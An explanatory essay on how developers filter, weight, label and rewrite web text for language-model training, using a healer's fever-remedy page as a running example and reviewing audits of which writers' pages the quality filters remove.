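# Choosing AI Training Data for Truth, Meaning and Good Effects When People Disagree About Values

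## What does it mean to choose an AI's training text by its value?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this from documents such as web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. Curation means deciding which documents to use in training, how often to repeat each one, and whether to label or rewrite it first. Most curation favours text that makes a model more skilled, for example at mathematics or answering questions. Some developers also want text that is truthful, meaningful or good in its effects, which is harder to define because informed people disagree in good faith about which texts qualify.

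It can be hard to decide whether a language model should learn from a particular web page. Suppose a village healer writes a page about how she treats fever with a tea made from the bark of a local tree. She includes the prayer she speaks over the patient and tells how the custom reached the village in her great-grandmother's time. Nobody has tested the bark in a clinical trial.

### The stages of training

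Pretraining comes first and takes longest. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. For Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI whose data and code are public, this stage used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, as Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues report in *Olmo 3* (2025). The procedure rewards a good guess at the healer's next word, without any check on whether the bark works.

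Midtraining is a shorter stage that continues the same kind of prediction on selected text, often mathematics, code and worked questions, with some general text mixed in. *OctoThinker* (2025) relays a report that the term first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, note that it still lacks a standard definition. In their tests on small models, a one-billion-parameter model that later trained on Python reached a prediction error of 1.888 when code made up 20% of the midtraining text, against 2.174 without the code. With mathematics in place of code, the error was 2.175. These experiments measured skills and not values, but they suggest that a modest share of selected text changes a model mostly on subjects close to that text.

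Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on example answers, then on ratings that mark one answer as better than another, and often on problems whose solutions a program can check. This stage uses far less data than pretraining. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, 150 billion of midtraining (including a stage on long documents) and 45 billion of post-training, less than 1% of the pretraining total. Developers can also use post-training to teach explicit principles. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers filtered sexual content and personal data out of the pretraining text. They then trained a second model on data about the principles it should follow, and merged it with a model trained for capability.

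### Five things a curator can do with a document

A curator can remove a page. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web. They cut these to 38.8 billion by keeping only English text and filtering out spam, adult sites, heavy repetition, and documents that were very short or very long. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Steps like these could remove the healer's page before anyone considered its value. If she writes in Wolof, the language filter drops it. If she posts only the prayer, the page may be too short. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists a widely copied rule that requires at least 50 words.

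A curator can repeat a document as well as keep or remove it. One scheme that Ettinger and colleagues illustrate removes the bottom 40% of documents by quality score and repeats the top 5% seven times. In *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024) put removal and repetition on one scale. A selection method assigns each document a whole number, where zero means it is left out, one means it is included once, and anything higher means it is repeated. So the curator has to decide how many copies of the healer's page, if any, should go into training.

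Labelling adds information to a document without changing its words. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models trained on documents together with their web addresses or topics. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), a model trained with detailed labels needed only 60 billion tokens to reach the performance that otherwise took 100 billion. Coarse labels at the start of a document made no noticeable difference. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues inserted a marker for potentially unsafe content into harmful passages. A curator could likewise keep the healer's page and label it "traditional medicine, untested". The label would still express the curator's judgment, but anyone who inspects the dataset could see and dispute it.

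Rewriting intervenes more deeply. Maini and colleagues had a language model rephrase harmful web text to explain its dangers, producing over 100 billion tokens. One of their examples starts from an archive page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, which includes the remark that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the new version, a parent tells a child that lynchings are a very painful part of the country's history. The opening printed in the paper omits Duluth, the year and the souvenir trade, and adds people hanging from trees, who are not in the original. The rewrite supplies a moral frame but is less accurate. Similarly, changing the healer's "this tea cures fever" to "people in this village treat fever with this tea" would make the sentence safer but remove her claim to know that the tea works.

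Finally, a curator can have a model generate a new document, and whoever writes the model's instructions chooses the document's lesson. Maini and colleagues turned pages with high harm scores into dialogues in which an assistant politely declines a request, and then turned those into educational articles with a moral lesson. A curator could use the healer's page to generate an exchange in which a worried parent asks about the tea and the assistant recommends a clinic.

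### From an idea to a threshold

Before any of these operations can run on billions of documents, someone has to operationalise the idea behind it, which means replacing a word such as "truthful" with a procedure that gives every document a score or a label. This requires a definition of the quality, a proxy (something measurable that stands in for it), a scorer that applies the proxy, and a threshold. In the Stanford lecture *Data, Data, and Data*, Held describes an early case. OpenAI built the training set for GPT-2 from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, using only links with at least three upvotes. Approval on Reddit was the proxy for a good page, the voters were the scorers, and three upvotes was the threshold.

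Albalak and colleagues write the last two steps as a formula. A utility function υ assigns each document x a number, and a filter keeps x if υ(x) exceeds a cut-off. In one of their examples, υ(x) is the probability that x is a Wikipedia article and the cut-off is 0.9. The notation is neutral, but a value judgement can enter at every step, for example if a curator tried to score the healer's page for truth.

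| Step | A choice for the healer's page | What the choice depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "Makes no false claim about the world", or "reports faithfully what people do and believe" | Whether an honest record of an untested belief counts as truthful |
| Proxy | Agreement with a medical reference work | Whose knowledge goes into the reference, and how to treat a remedy that is missing from it |
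| Scorer | A doctor, a villager, a paid crowdworker or another language model | Whose reading of the page prevails |
| Threshold | Keep at 0.4 and above, or only at 0.6 | Whether it is worse to keep a false page or to lose a true one |

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper about testing AI systems, explain why it helps to separate the definition from the later steps. Social scientists who measure contested ideas such as democracy first write down what they mean, then design an instrument. A written definition lets people who could never inspect a classifier object to what it is meant to detect. If nobody writes the definition down, the same choices are built into the instrument, where few people besides engineers can examine them. Wallach and colleagues also treat the choice of annotators as a substantive decision. Members of a social group may notice things that linguists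 miss, while crowdworkers usually cost least.

Even a technical choice like where to set a threshold involves judging which kind of error is worse. Maini and colleagues scored documents for danger with two separate classifiers and kept the higher score, because they wanted to miss as few unsafe documents as possible. This rule also flags more harmless text, which they partly offset by rewriting flagged pages instead of deleting them all. In a pool of 9.7 billion documents, moving a cut-off by five percentage points of the ranking changes how about 485 million documents are treated.

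In practice, a text's value usually means how much it improves the model's later performance. Xu and colleagues call an example high-quality when devoting training budget to it improves the model at the chosen target. This definition is clear, but it leaves the question of value to whoever chooses the target. It also tends to combine many qualities into one. *propella-1* (2026) objects that a single number discards information curators need, and scores properties such as reasoning depth and commercial bias separately. The same reasoning supports scoring truth, meaning and effects separately.

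### Two curators and one page

Suppose that a physician and an anthropologist each score the healer's page from 0 to 5.

The physician gives the page a 1 for truth because the sentence a reader might act on, the one about the bark, makes a claim about bodies that no evidence supports. The anthropologist gives it a 4 because it accurately describes what people in the village do. Part of the difficulty is that the page contains three sorts of text. The remedy is a testable claim, the history is a claim about the past that may rest on memory alone, and the prayer is a request, which most people would call neither true nor false. Philosophers have rival theories of truth, but agreeing on one would not settle how to combine the three parts into one score.

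Their positions reverse when they rate the page for meaning. The physician, who has seen many people lie ill among strangers, gives it a 4 because it connects a sick person to a community and its dead. Her colleague gives it a 2. He considers a text meaningful if it adds to understanding, and he thinks this one adds little because he has read almost the same prayer in dozens of other places and the history has no names or dates.

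To judge the page's effects, the physician and the anthropologist have to predict the answers of a model trained on it and billions of other pages, because hardly anyone will read the page in the dataset itself. The physician expects the model to repeat the remedy to a parent whose child needs a hospital, and gives the page a 1. The anthropologist expects a model trained without such pages to misunderstand a parent who mentions the tea and so advise that parent badly, and he gives it a 4. Since a single page makes almost no difference either way, they are really scoring a rule for all pages of this sort, and a sensible rule may be wrong for some of them.

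### Facts, values and the right to decide

Part of this dispute concerns facts. A clinical trial could show whether the bark lowers a fever, and an experiment with two models could show whether a model trained on such pages recommends them to parents. Both curators ought to take the results into account.

Other parts of the disagreement are about values. No experiment could settle them, although argument sometimes does. If the bark turned out to be useless but harmless, the curators would still have to weigh a small risk that some parent delays treatment against the loss of a people's record of itself. They could agree on every probability and still weigh the two differently.

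People also disagree about who is entitled to decide. The healer might agree that her page is worth learning from but object that nobody asked her. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that many people whose writing fills web datasets contribute without consent or even awareness. They also observe that judgements about which answers are better often come from very few people. Peking University, for example, hired 28 in-house annotators for its safety preference dataset. A critic could accept every label they wrote and still deny that they had the right to decide for everyone. A more accurate classifier would not answer this objection, which calls for a change in procedure, such as consent or representation.

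Real disputes mix all three, and words like "harmful" make this harder to see. Someone who calls the healer's page harmful may be predicting an injury, ranking safety above tradition, or claiming the authority to protect other people's children. It helps to find out which before choosing a remedy.

### Pluralism and relativism

A curator can accept that people disagree about values without accepting relativism, the view that moral claims are true only relative to a culture or a person. For a relativist, "it is wrong to spread this remedy" can be true in the physician's hospital and false in the village, with neither side mistaken. Value pluralism instead holds that there are several real values, which can conflict and cannot all be reduced to one. A pluralist thinks that the child's health and the survival of the custom both matter, in the hospital as much as in the village, and that no formula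 converts one into the other.

The distinction between relativism and pluralism matters to anyone who builds one model for users everywhere. A relativist has little basis for choosing whose culture sets the threshold, and could avoid the choice only by training a model for each culture. Relativism doesn't imply tolerance either, since "nobody should impose their morality" is itself a moral claim and would hold only for some cultures. A pluralist can call some verdicts mistaken. For example, a curator who gave no weight to the child's life would be wrong whatever her upbringing. If two curators both give it weight but set different thresholds, the pluralist may find both defensible.

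People can reasonably disagree about a question that has a single right answer, if the evidence is thin or there are many considerations to weigh. So good-faith disagreement about values doesn't prove that value questions have single right answers or that they don't. A developer can take the disagreement seriously without first deciding which is true.

### Leaving the crawl as it is

A developer might hope to avoid all these judgements by training on unfiltered web text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) gives this idea some technical support. Its experiments compared training on a larger pool of data with training on what common filters kept, which was between 13% and about half of it. The results suggest that pretraining is "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text. Training on unfiltered text is also arguably fairer, because a developer who removes little text exercises less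 discretion over whose pages are included.

But a web crawl is already a selection. Ziems and colleagues stress that Common Crawl is not a random sample of the internet. Its crawler takes partial monthly snapshots and reaches pages by following links from a list of starting sites that volunteers first assembled in 2008. The result leans heavily towards English and favours wikis, news sites and blogs. A minority of active users writes most of what is on the web, and people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries are over-represented in that minority. Held adds that more and more websites now block crawlers to keep their text out of AI training, which skews the remaining text further.

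Copying also skews a raw crawl. After the first filters, Ettinger and colleagues found that 67% of the remaining web documents were exact duplicates. Each copy counts separately, so a developer who trains on the crawl unchanged accepts that a fever syrup advertisement reproduced on a thousand sites will have a thousand times the weight of the healer's single page.

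## How do developers decide which text is good?

Few developers train on an unfiltered web crawl. They start with billions of pages, so they first run the filters that need little compute and save the more demanding ones for the pages that remain. They typically start with lists of forbidden words and sites, then apply rules about page layout, and finally use small models called classifiers to score each page. To decide whether to add a filter, developers usually train a small model on the remaining text and measure how well that model does on standard benchmarks.

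### Blocklists and layout rules

The simplest filter is a list of words. C4, a 2019 web dataset commonly included in later training sets, excludes every page that contains any word from a "bad words" list (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*). Because one listed word is enough, regardless of context, the filter can remove a page of sexual health advice along with the pornography.

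Developers can apply site lists even earlier. The developers of RefinedWeb, the dataset behind the Falcon models, checked each page's address before processing its text, according to *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023). They combined existing lists of sites with a score for the address itself. This takes almost no computing, but it removes a listed site's good pages along with its bad ones and misses bad pages on unlisted sites. FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token dataset from the company Hugging Face, relies on site lists to keep out pornography and abuse. Penedo and colleagues warn that FineWeb still contains a significant number of documents that people could consider toxic.

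Layout rules are meant to remove menus, adverts and gibberish. To find such rules, Penedo and colleagues compared two versions of one old crawl, one of which had produced better models, on over 50 statistics such as average line length. Where the versions differed, they set a threshold that would mostly catch pages from the worse version. This gave 16 candidate rules, which they tested by training small models. They kept three, which remove a page if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, or at least 67% of its lines have fewer than 30 characters. Together these rules removed about 22% of the text and raised the average test score by about 1%.

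Verse has short lines and often lacks full stops, so the healer's prayer, posted alone, could fail two of the three rules. It would fail because it resembles a navigation menu by these measures, not because anyone at Hugging Face decided to exclude prayers.

### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier scores a whole passage instead of looking for single words. Developers train a small model on passages that people have labelled abusive or harmless, then drop text whose predicted probability of abuse exceeds a cut-off. Dolma, an open dataset of three trillion tokens, was filtered with both such classifiers and fixed rules. In principle, a classifier can tell a slur in a threat from the same slur in a history lesson, which a word list can't do. But it also reproduces its labellers' idea of abuse, and its mistakes may affect some groups of writers more than others.

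A developer may want to remove abusive text from the training data even if doing so doesn't improve test scores. But removing it may not make the model behave better. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* cites an argument that developers can more easily train toxic behaviour out of a model that has seen toxic text.

### Resemblance to a reference corpus

For GPT-3, OpenAI compared web pages with text that it already trusted, as *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) explains in an appendix. One pile of examples held Wikipedia, a collection of books, and WebText, the Reddit-approved pages behind GPT-2. A second pile held unfiltered pages from Common Crawl. OpenAI trained a simple classifier to tell the piles apart and used it to give every crawled page a score between 0 and 1, where a score near 1 means that the page looks like the trusted pile. It then kept a page if

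Pareto(α) > 1 − score, with α = 9.

The left side is a random number, drawn separately for each page from a distribution in which small numbers are common and large ones are rare. In the software that OpenAI used, the chance that this number exceeds a value t is (1 + t)^(−α). So the filter keeps a page with probability (2 − score)^(−9).

| Score | Chance that the page survives |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% |
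| 0.9 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.2% |

OpenAI wanted mostly high-scoring pages but also a few unlike the trusted examples. It set the filter's strictness parameter to 9 to match the scores WebText received, so Reddit's voters influenced both the examples and how strict the filter was.

How much text the filter keeps depends heavily on α. With the classifier in *The Pile* (2021), a paper about an open dataset of the same name, α = 1 keeps 59% of the crawl and α = 9 keeps 6%. The dataset's developers chose α = 3, which keeps 24%, because that gave them the amount of text they needed.

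A stricter filter of this kind doesn't always give a better model. For *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), Leo Gao rebuilt one, used it at different strengths to make equally large datasets, and trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on them. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, his results show that aggressive filtering can hurt performance. Gao suggests this is due to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it.

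Later developers kept the method and changed the trusted pile. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared several ways of scoring pages and got the best results from fastText, a fast classifier that works from words and short sequences of words. Its developers tried Wikipedia, books and a mix like OpenAI's as the trusted pile, but settled on answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, plus machine-written examples for training assistants (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, 2026). Their classifier therefore favored pages that resembled helpful replies, while OpenAI's favored pages that resembled an encyclopedia, a book or a popular link. None of these classifiers checks whether a page's claims are true. The healer's page would probably score badly with either trusted pile, though it might score near the top if the pile were a folklore archive.

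### Scores for educational value

Hugging Face's report on its FineWeb dataset describes "high quality" as "not a very well defined term". For a smaller dataset called FineWeb-Edu, the developers used a narrower criterion, how useful a page would be for teaching children. They had a large language model grade a sample of pages, then trained a small classifier to predict the grades.

Meta's model Llama-3-70B-Instruct graded the pages. Under its prompt, each page started at zero and gained a point for each criterion it met.

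| Point | What the page must do | What this rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give "some basic information relevant to educational topics", even among adverts | School subject matter |
| 2 | Address "elements pertinent to education", even if superficial or disorganised | More of the same |
| 3 | Introduce "key concepts relevant to school curricula" in a coherent way | A match with the syllabus |
| 4 | Resemble a textbook chapter, for example with exercises, at a level that children can follow | Textbook form and simplicity |
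| 5 | Reason in detail and in an easy style, with no "non-educational or complex content" | Clarity and purity |

The developers kept the level low so that Llama wouldn't favour highly technical pages such as the abstracts of scientific papers. No criterion mentions accuracy. Llama may mark down an obvious error anyway, but a clear, well-organised lesson that teaches a falsehood could meet every criterion in the prompt. The healer's page would probably earn one point for its information about medicine, and perhaps a second, but no more, since school curricula cover neither her tea nor her prayer.

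Llama graded roughly half a million pages, though the two published accounts differ slightly. Hugging Face reports 450,000 grades for training the classifier and 45,000 for checking it, while Penedo and colleagues report 410,000 and 50,000. Grading all of FineWeb with such a large model would have taken far too much computing, so the developers needed the small classifier. In this classifier, an embedding model turns a page into a list of numbers that reflects its content, and a regression turns the list into a predicted grade. The developers trained only the regression on Llama's grades. They rounded each prediction to a whole number and kept the pages with a grade of 3 or higher.

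The classifier reached an F1 score of 82% on the pages used to check it. F1 combines the share of selected pages that were correct choices with the share of all correct pages that the classifier found. A page counted as correct if Llama had given it a 3 or more, so the 82% measures agreement with Llama, not with any teacher.

The filter removed about 92% of FineWeb and left 1.3 trillion tokens. A cut-off of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion, as *GneissWeb* (2025) also reports, and Hugging Face released that looser version too. Pages graded exactly 2 therefore hold about 4.1 trillion tokens, about three times as much text as FineWeb-Edu.

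Other developers use similar scores. Meta used Llama 2 to help build the quality classifiers for Llama 3. For *FinePDFs-Edu*, Hugging Face extended its method to PDF documents in 69 languages, using a Qwen model as the grader. Earlier models therefore help determine which text later models are trained on.

### What the test scores show

Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each dataset. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and ARC. MMLU covers academic and professional subjects, such as astronomy, medical genetics and world religions, and ARC covers school science. Guessing gets about 25% on either test. Replacing FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu raised the share of correct answers from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while one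 trained on the next-best public dataset needed 300 billion for a similar result.

These gains are real, but the filter favors the same kind of material that the tests cover. The prompt picks out pages that teach school subjects, and ARC tests knowledge of school science. HellaSwag and PIQA test everyday common sense, such as what is likely to happen next or how to do a simple physical task. Hugging Face found that cut-offs above 3 made models significantly worse on both. Even a cut-off of 3 slightly lowered HellaSwag scores in the longer training run. The developers picked 3 as the best compromise between the two kinds of test, without having to decide whether pages that scored 2 were worth learning from.

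Training on FineWeb-Edu also made models worse at predicting some kinds of text, as measured by perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options that a model faces at each token, so lower is better. It fell from 12.2 to 10.2 on academic papers, but rose from 23.8 to 29.9 on Reddit posts and from 13.7 to 19.0 on Wikipedia's articles about the arts and entertainment. The filter had also shifted the mix of topics towards education and history and away from film, travel and business. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their models only on academic benchmarks and before post-training, and that tests closer to how people use language models might be more reliable.

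### Do the scores measure educational value?

If a classifier measures how educational a page's content is, the page should keep roughly the same score when its style changes but its content doesn't. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested this in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep every fact, add nothing and stay within 10% of the original length. The mean score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Mean scores from two similar Nvidia classifiers rose more, from 1.17 to 1.60 and from 1.18 to 1.59. In a second test on FineWeb-Edu's classifier, average scores rose in all 26 subject areas.

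Some pages crossed the cut-off of 3. The paper's abstract gives their share as about 7% for FineWeb-Edu. The body gives 6% for FineWeb-Edu, 5% for one Nvidia classifier and just over 7% for the other, so 6% is probably the better figure for FineWeb-Edu. Because FineWeb-Edu keeps only about 8% of its source text, I roughly estimate that a change of style alone could enlarge the selection by more than half.

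One of the pages was a customer's note about a cup of tea with chocolate chips and rose. It scored 0.52 in the customer's own words and 2.76 when rewritten as an article on the "Preparation and Experience of a Notable Cup of Tea". FineWeb-Edu's developers round their scores, so 2.76 becomes 3 and the rewritten note passes their filter. Rewriting raised a blogger's haiku from −0.04 to 1.79, which is still too low to pass. It hardly changed the score of a lesson on binary code, which had started at 4.17.

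Part of the rise is justified. The prompt's criteria include organised and coherent writing, and pupils may well learn more from a tidy page than an untidy one. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also acknowledge that the rewriting model made some mistakes, so the content didn't stay exactly the same. But it's hard to see what a pupil could learn from the second version of the tea note that they couldn't learn from the first. The healer's page could get a similar rise if somebody rewrote it as an encyclopedia entry about her village.

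Some of the error seems to come from the grader that the classifiers imitate. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz gave the FineWeb-Edu prompt to human raters, all master's students on a language-processing course. Three raters graded each of 100 pages, and their grades averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1, a slightly newer model than FineWeb-Edu's grader. The researchers had chosen pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap isn't an estimate for the average web page. But it suggests that Llama's grades are too high on the pages where style makes the most difference.

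A curator could grade pages for truth or wisdom the same way, by giving a large model a new prompt and training a small model to imitate its grades. Without a test like this one, the curator wouldn't know whether the scores reflected wisdom or a solemn tone.

### What a quality classifier selects

Nait Saada and colleagues studied the other kind of classifier, which compares pages with a trusted pile. Developers commonly believe that it finds pages similar to those in the pile. The mathematics points to something else. An ideal classifier of this kind gives a page x the score

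s(x) = p_trusted(x) / (p_trusted(x) + p_crawl(x)),

where p_trusted(x) is the probability of such a page in the trusted pile and p_crawl(x) is its probability in the crawl. A page can therefore score well because it is rare in the crawl. Suppose that recipes make up 2% of the trusted pile and 4% of the crawl, while geometry proofs make up 1% and 0.1%. Recipes are more typical of the trusted pile, but they score 0.33 and the proofs score 0.91.

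The experiments fit this account. When Nait Saada and colleagues trained small models on increasingly strict selections, scores on an easy version of ARC generally rose. But with most of the trusted piles, models predicted the trusted text better at first and then worse as the selection got stricter. For two of the piles, models trained on the strictest selections predicted the trusted text worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl.

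In another experiment, the researchers built a trusted pile large enough to train on directly. A model trained on it scored 50.1%. They also used the pile as the reference for a new classifier, and a second model trained on the top 1% of what that classifier selected scored 53.8%. They think the second model did better because the filter works mainly by removing junk and skips the parts of the trusted pile that look like junk. They recommend using such filters to remove bad data at scale, not to find a small "golden" subset. They didn't test grades like FineWeb-Edu's, which predict a language model's rating without comparing two piles.

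A developer who wants to select text for its values could train a classifier to find web pages that resemble trusted works of moral wisdom. But the classifier would favor whatever distinguishes those works from ordinary web pages, which might be old-fashioned vocabulary. It would probably give a low score to good advice in a casual forum comment.

### Training without a filter

Filtering has helped models trained with limited computing power. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* tested what happens when more is available. It compared a sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept only 2.1% of the text. The sample had about 670 million tokens, few enough to train on many times over. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse on the unfiltered sample than on most of the filtered versions, and longer training seemed unlikely to change that. Models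 with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version. Larger models even gained from extra pages with their words in random order, perhaps because "France" and "Paris" still appear close together on a shuffled page.

For a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens, the researchers project that training on unfiltered text would start to beat training on text selected by a standard filter at around 10^30 arithmetic operations. They cite an estimate of 5 × 10^26 for the largest training runs so far, which is 2,000 times less, and a forecast of 10^29 by 2030. The projection also extrapolates far beyond the experiments, where the largest sample had 10 billion tokens. For now, developers still have reason to filter, and they have to choose which small part of the web to use.

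The result weakens one defence of filtering, which is that removing a page is a purely technical decision because the model gets better without it. If a model with enough computing power gets worse without the page, the developer needs another reason to remove it, such as that the page is false or cruel, and has to defend that reason as a judgement about the page's content.

Filtering by values may still be useful. The researchers mainly measured how well a model predicts three bodies of text: C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written texts. A model that improves on all three may also become better at predicting insults and conspiracy theories. We can't tell from prediction error which kind of text the model will produce when a worried parent asks about a fever.

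Falsehoods also differ from noise. A large model can apparently learn to distinguish random strings from real language, but the researchers expect that a model trained on enough pages that call Copenhagen the capital of France will learn the wrong capital. They argue that such pages are rare. As a brief check, they used GPT-5 mini to compare web pages with the correct answers to MMLU questions. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages supported the right answer and 0.23 contradicted it. However, few people spread rumours about medical genetics, so folk remedies would be a harder test. If most pages that mention the healer's bark claim that it cures fever, a model with more computing power will probably learn that claim better.

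## Whose writing do the filters keep and whose do they drop?

A filter that discards most of the web won't discard the same share of everyone's writing. Researchers audit a filter by collecting pages whose authors they know something about, running the pages through it, and comparing the share it keeps from each group of authors.

A training set might contain far fewer pages by healers than by hospitals for several reasons. The healers' pages might have less of the quality the developer wants, such as correct medical advice. The filter's proxy for that quality might instead respond to style or prestige, so the filter drops a healer's correct advice because it is chatty. Or healers may have put so little on the web that their writing would be scarce even without a filter. A better classifier could correct for style, but it couldn't make up for missing pages.

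### The C4 blocklist

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version built without C4's list of forbidden words. The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8%. Those pages held 21% of the text, presumably because a longer page is more likely to include a listed word.

The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Among pages that mention a gender, religion, race or sexual orientation, the list was most likely to remove those about sexual orientation. In a hand check of 50 such pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were non-offensive or non-sexual. Most pages in this small sample were therefore the kind the list was meant to remove,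 but the clusters suggest that harmless pages were much more common among all the removed pages.

C4 has no record of who wrote each page, so Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate which variety of American English each page resembles. The model was built from 60 million tweets and census data about the places they came from. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages closest to African American English and 32% of those closest to Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% for White-aligned English. One likely reason is that the list includes a slur that Black speakers have reclaimed, and the filter treats the word the same way whoever uses it.

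The blocklist doesn't explain most of the scarcity, though. Only 0.07% of the pages in C4 are closest to African American English, and putting the removed pages back would raise that to only about 0.11%. The rest of the shortfall must come from the crawl, from C4's other rules, or from the dialect model, which learned the dialect from tweets and may fail to recognise it on web pages.

The word list still has some influence because C4 is still in use. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) names C4 among the filtered datasets that developers rely on. FineWeb uses site lists instead of a word list.

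### School newspapers and GPT-3's filter

Gururangan, Card and colleagues built a replica of GPT-3's filter for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). The filter scores a page by how closely it resembles Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. They ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. The genre is roughly constant across these articles, since most of the writers are teenagers covering school events, films and politics. The researchers could also use each school's postcode to link its newspaper to census figures.

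For 968 of the schools, the researchers estimated how the average score changed with each factor while the others stayed fixed. Scores were higher at larger schools and where homes cost more, more adults had degrees and fewer people lived in rural areas. Each effect is modest. Doubling home values adds one point on a 100-point scale, and all the factors together explain 14% of the variation between schools. Public schools scored 1.5 points higher than private ones.

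But wealth, education and city life tend to go together. Suppose one school is in a fully urban area where 60% of adults have degrees, and another is in a fully rural area where 20% do and homes cost a quarter as much. By the published coefficients, the urban school would score about 11 points higher. GPT-3's filter magnifies such a gap, because a page's chance of being kept rises steeply with its score. If the rural articles scored 0.30 and the urban ones 0.41, the filter would keep about 0.8% of the rural articles and 1.5% of the urban ones.

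None of this shows whether the urban articles were better written. Richer schools may have more staff to edit the paper, and the study has no independent grades for the articles. It does, however, compare the filter with three other judgements of quality:

- **Factual news.** Fact-checkers had rated some news outlets high for factual reporting and others low. Across about 17,600 articles, the filter's scores for the two groups did not differ significantly.
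- **Exam essays.** In 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The exam question mattered far more. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored about 70 points higher than essays about whether it is best to travel in a group, a question that invited personal stories.
- **Literary prizes.** Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays tended to score lower than fan fiction.

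The literary test is the weakest of these, since a filter meant to find text like Wikipedia wouldn't be expected to favor plays. The news test matters most to a curator who wants truthful text. Its ratings apply to whole outlets, so a reliable article in an unreliable outlet counts as unreliable, but if the filter tracked accuracy, some difference between reliable and unreliable outlets should still have appeared.

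Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI still uses this filter, because developers often describe their filtering too vaguely for anyone to reproduce it. DataComp-LM's classifier still uses the same general method. Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) call both that classifier and FineWeb-Edu's "widely used" in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*. The school-newspaper figures don't apply to either classifier, because DataComp-LM's uses a different set of trusted texts and FineWeb-Edu's imitates a language model's grades.

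### What website owners write about themselves

Many websites have an "about" page where the owners describe themselves. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) gathered these pages from 10.3 million sites for *AboutMe* and extracted the owners' interests, occupations and locations where they could. They then ran ten filters on another page from each site. With most filters they removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, so a group whose pages scored like everyone else's would lose about 10% of them.

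A replica of GPT-3's filter removed 33% of the pages from home inspectors' sites and 24% of those from estate agents' sites. When the researchers instead kept only the top-scoring 10% of pages, 38% of news correspondents' pages remained. A classifier trained on Wikipedia alone removed 20% of the pages by people who call themselves "momma". These filters seem to respond mainly to topic. In a regression, many topics had a stronger effect than the site owner's continent or whether the owner was a person or an organisation, especially for the quality classifiers.

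Several developers adopted Gopher's rules, a set of fixed limits on length, repetition and symbols. These rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages. Lucy and colleagues had expected organisations to do better, because they can afford editors, but organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive, which such rules are meant to catch. The rules also removed 42% of jewellery designers' pages but only 16% of hypnotherapists', so they don't single out unproven medicine. The quality classifiers gave slightly lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations, but a country's scores had no significant link to its GDP.

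Language detectors produced the clearest regional gap. One was 2.4 times more likely to remove a page linked to Eastern Asia than one linked to Northern Europe, even though another detector had already classified every page in the collection as English. Asia still had the lowest language scores of any continental region when the researchers held topic and length constant. Detectors sometimes misclassified English text because it contained foreign names, but many of the pages did mix languages. If the healer wrote in English but gave her prayer in Wolof, a detector might drop the whole page.

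Most of the quality classifiers in this audit come from models released between 2020 and 2023, such as GPT-3 and the first LLaMA. Language detection is still a standard step, for example in FineWeb and Olmo 3, so the regional finding is probably the most relevant to current practice. Newer detectors may make fewer mistakes, though.

### Which regions appear in FineWeb?

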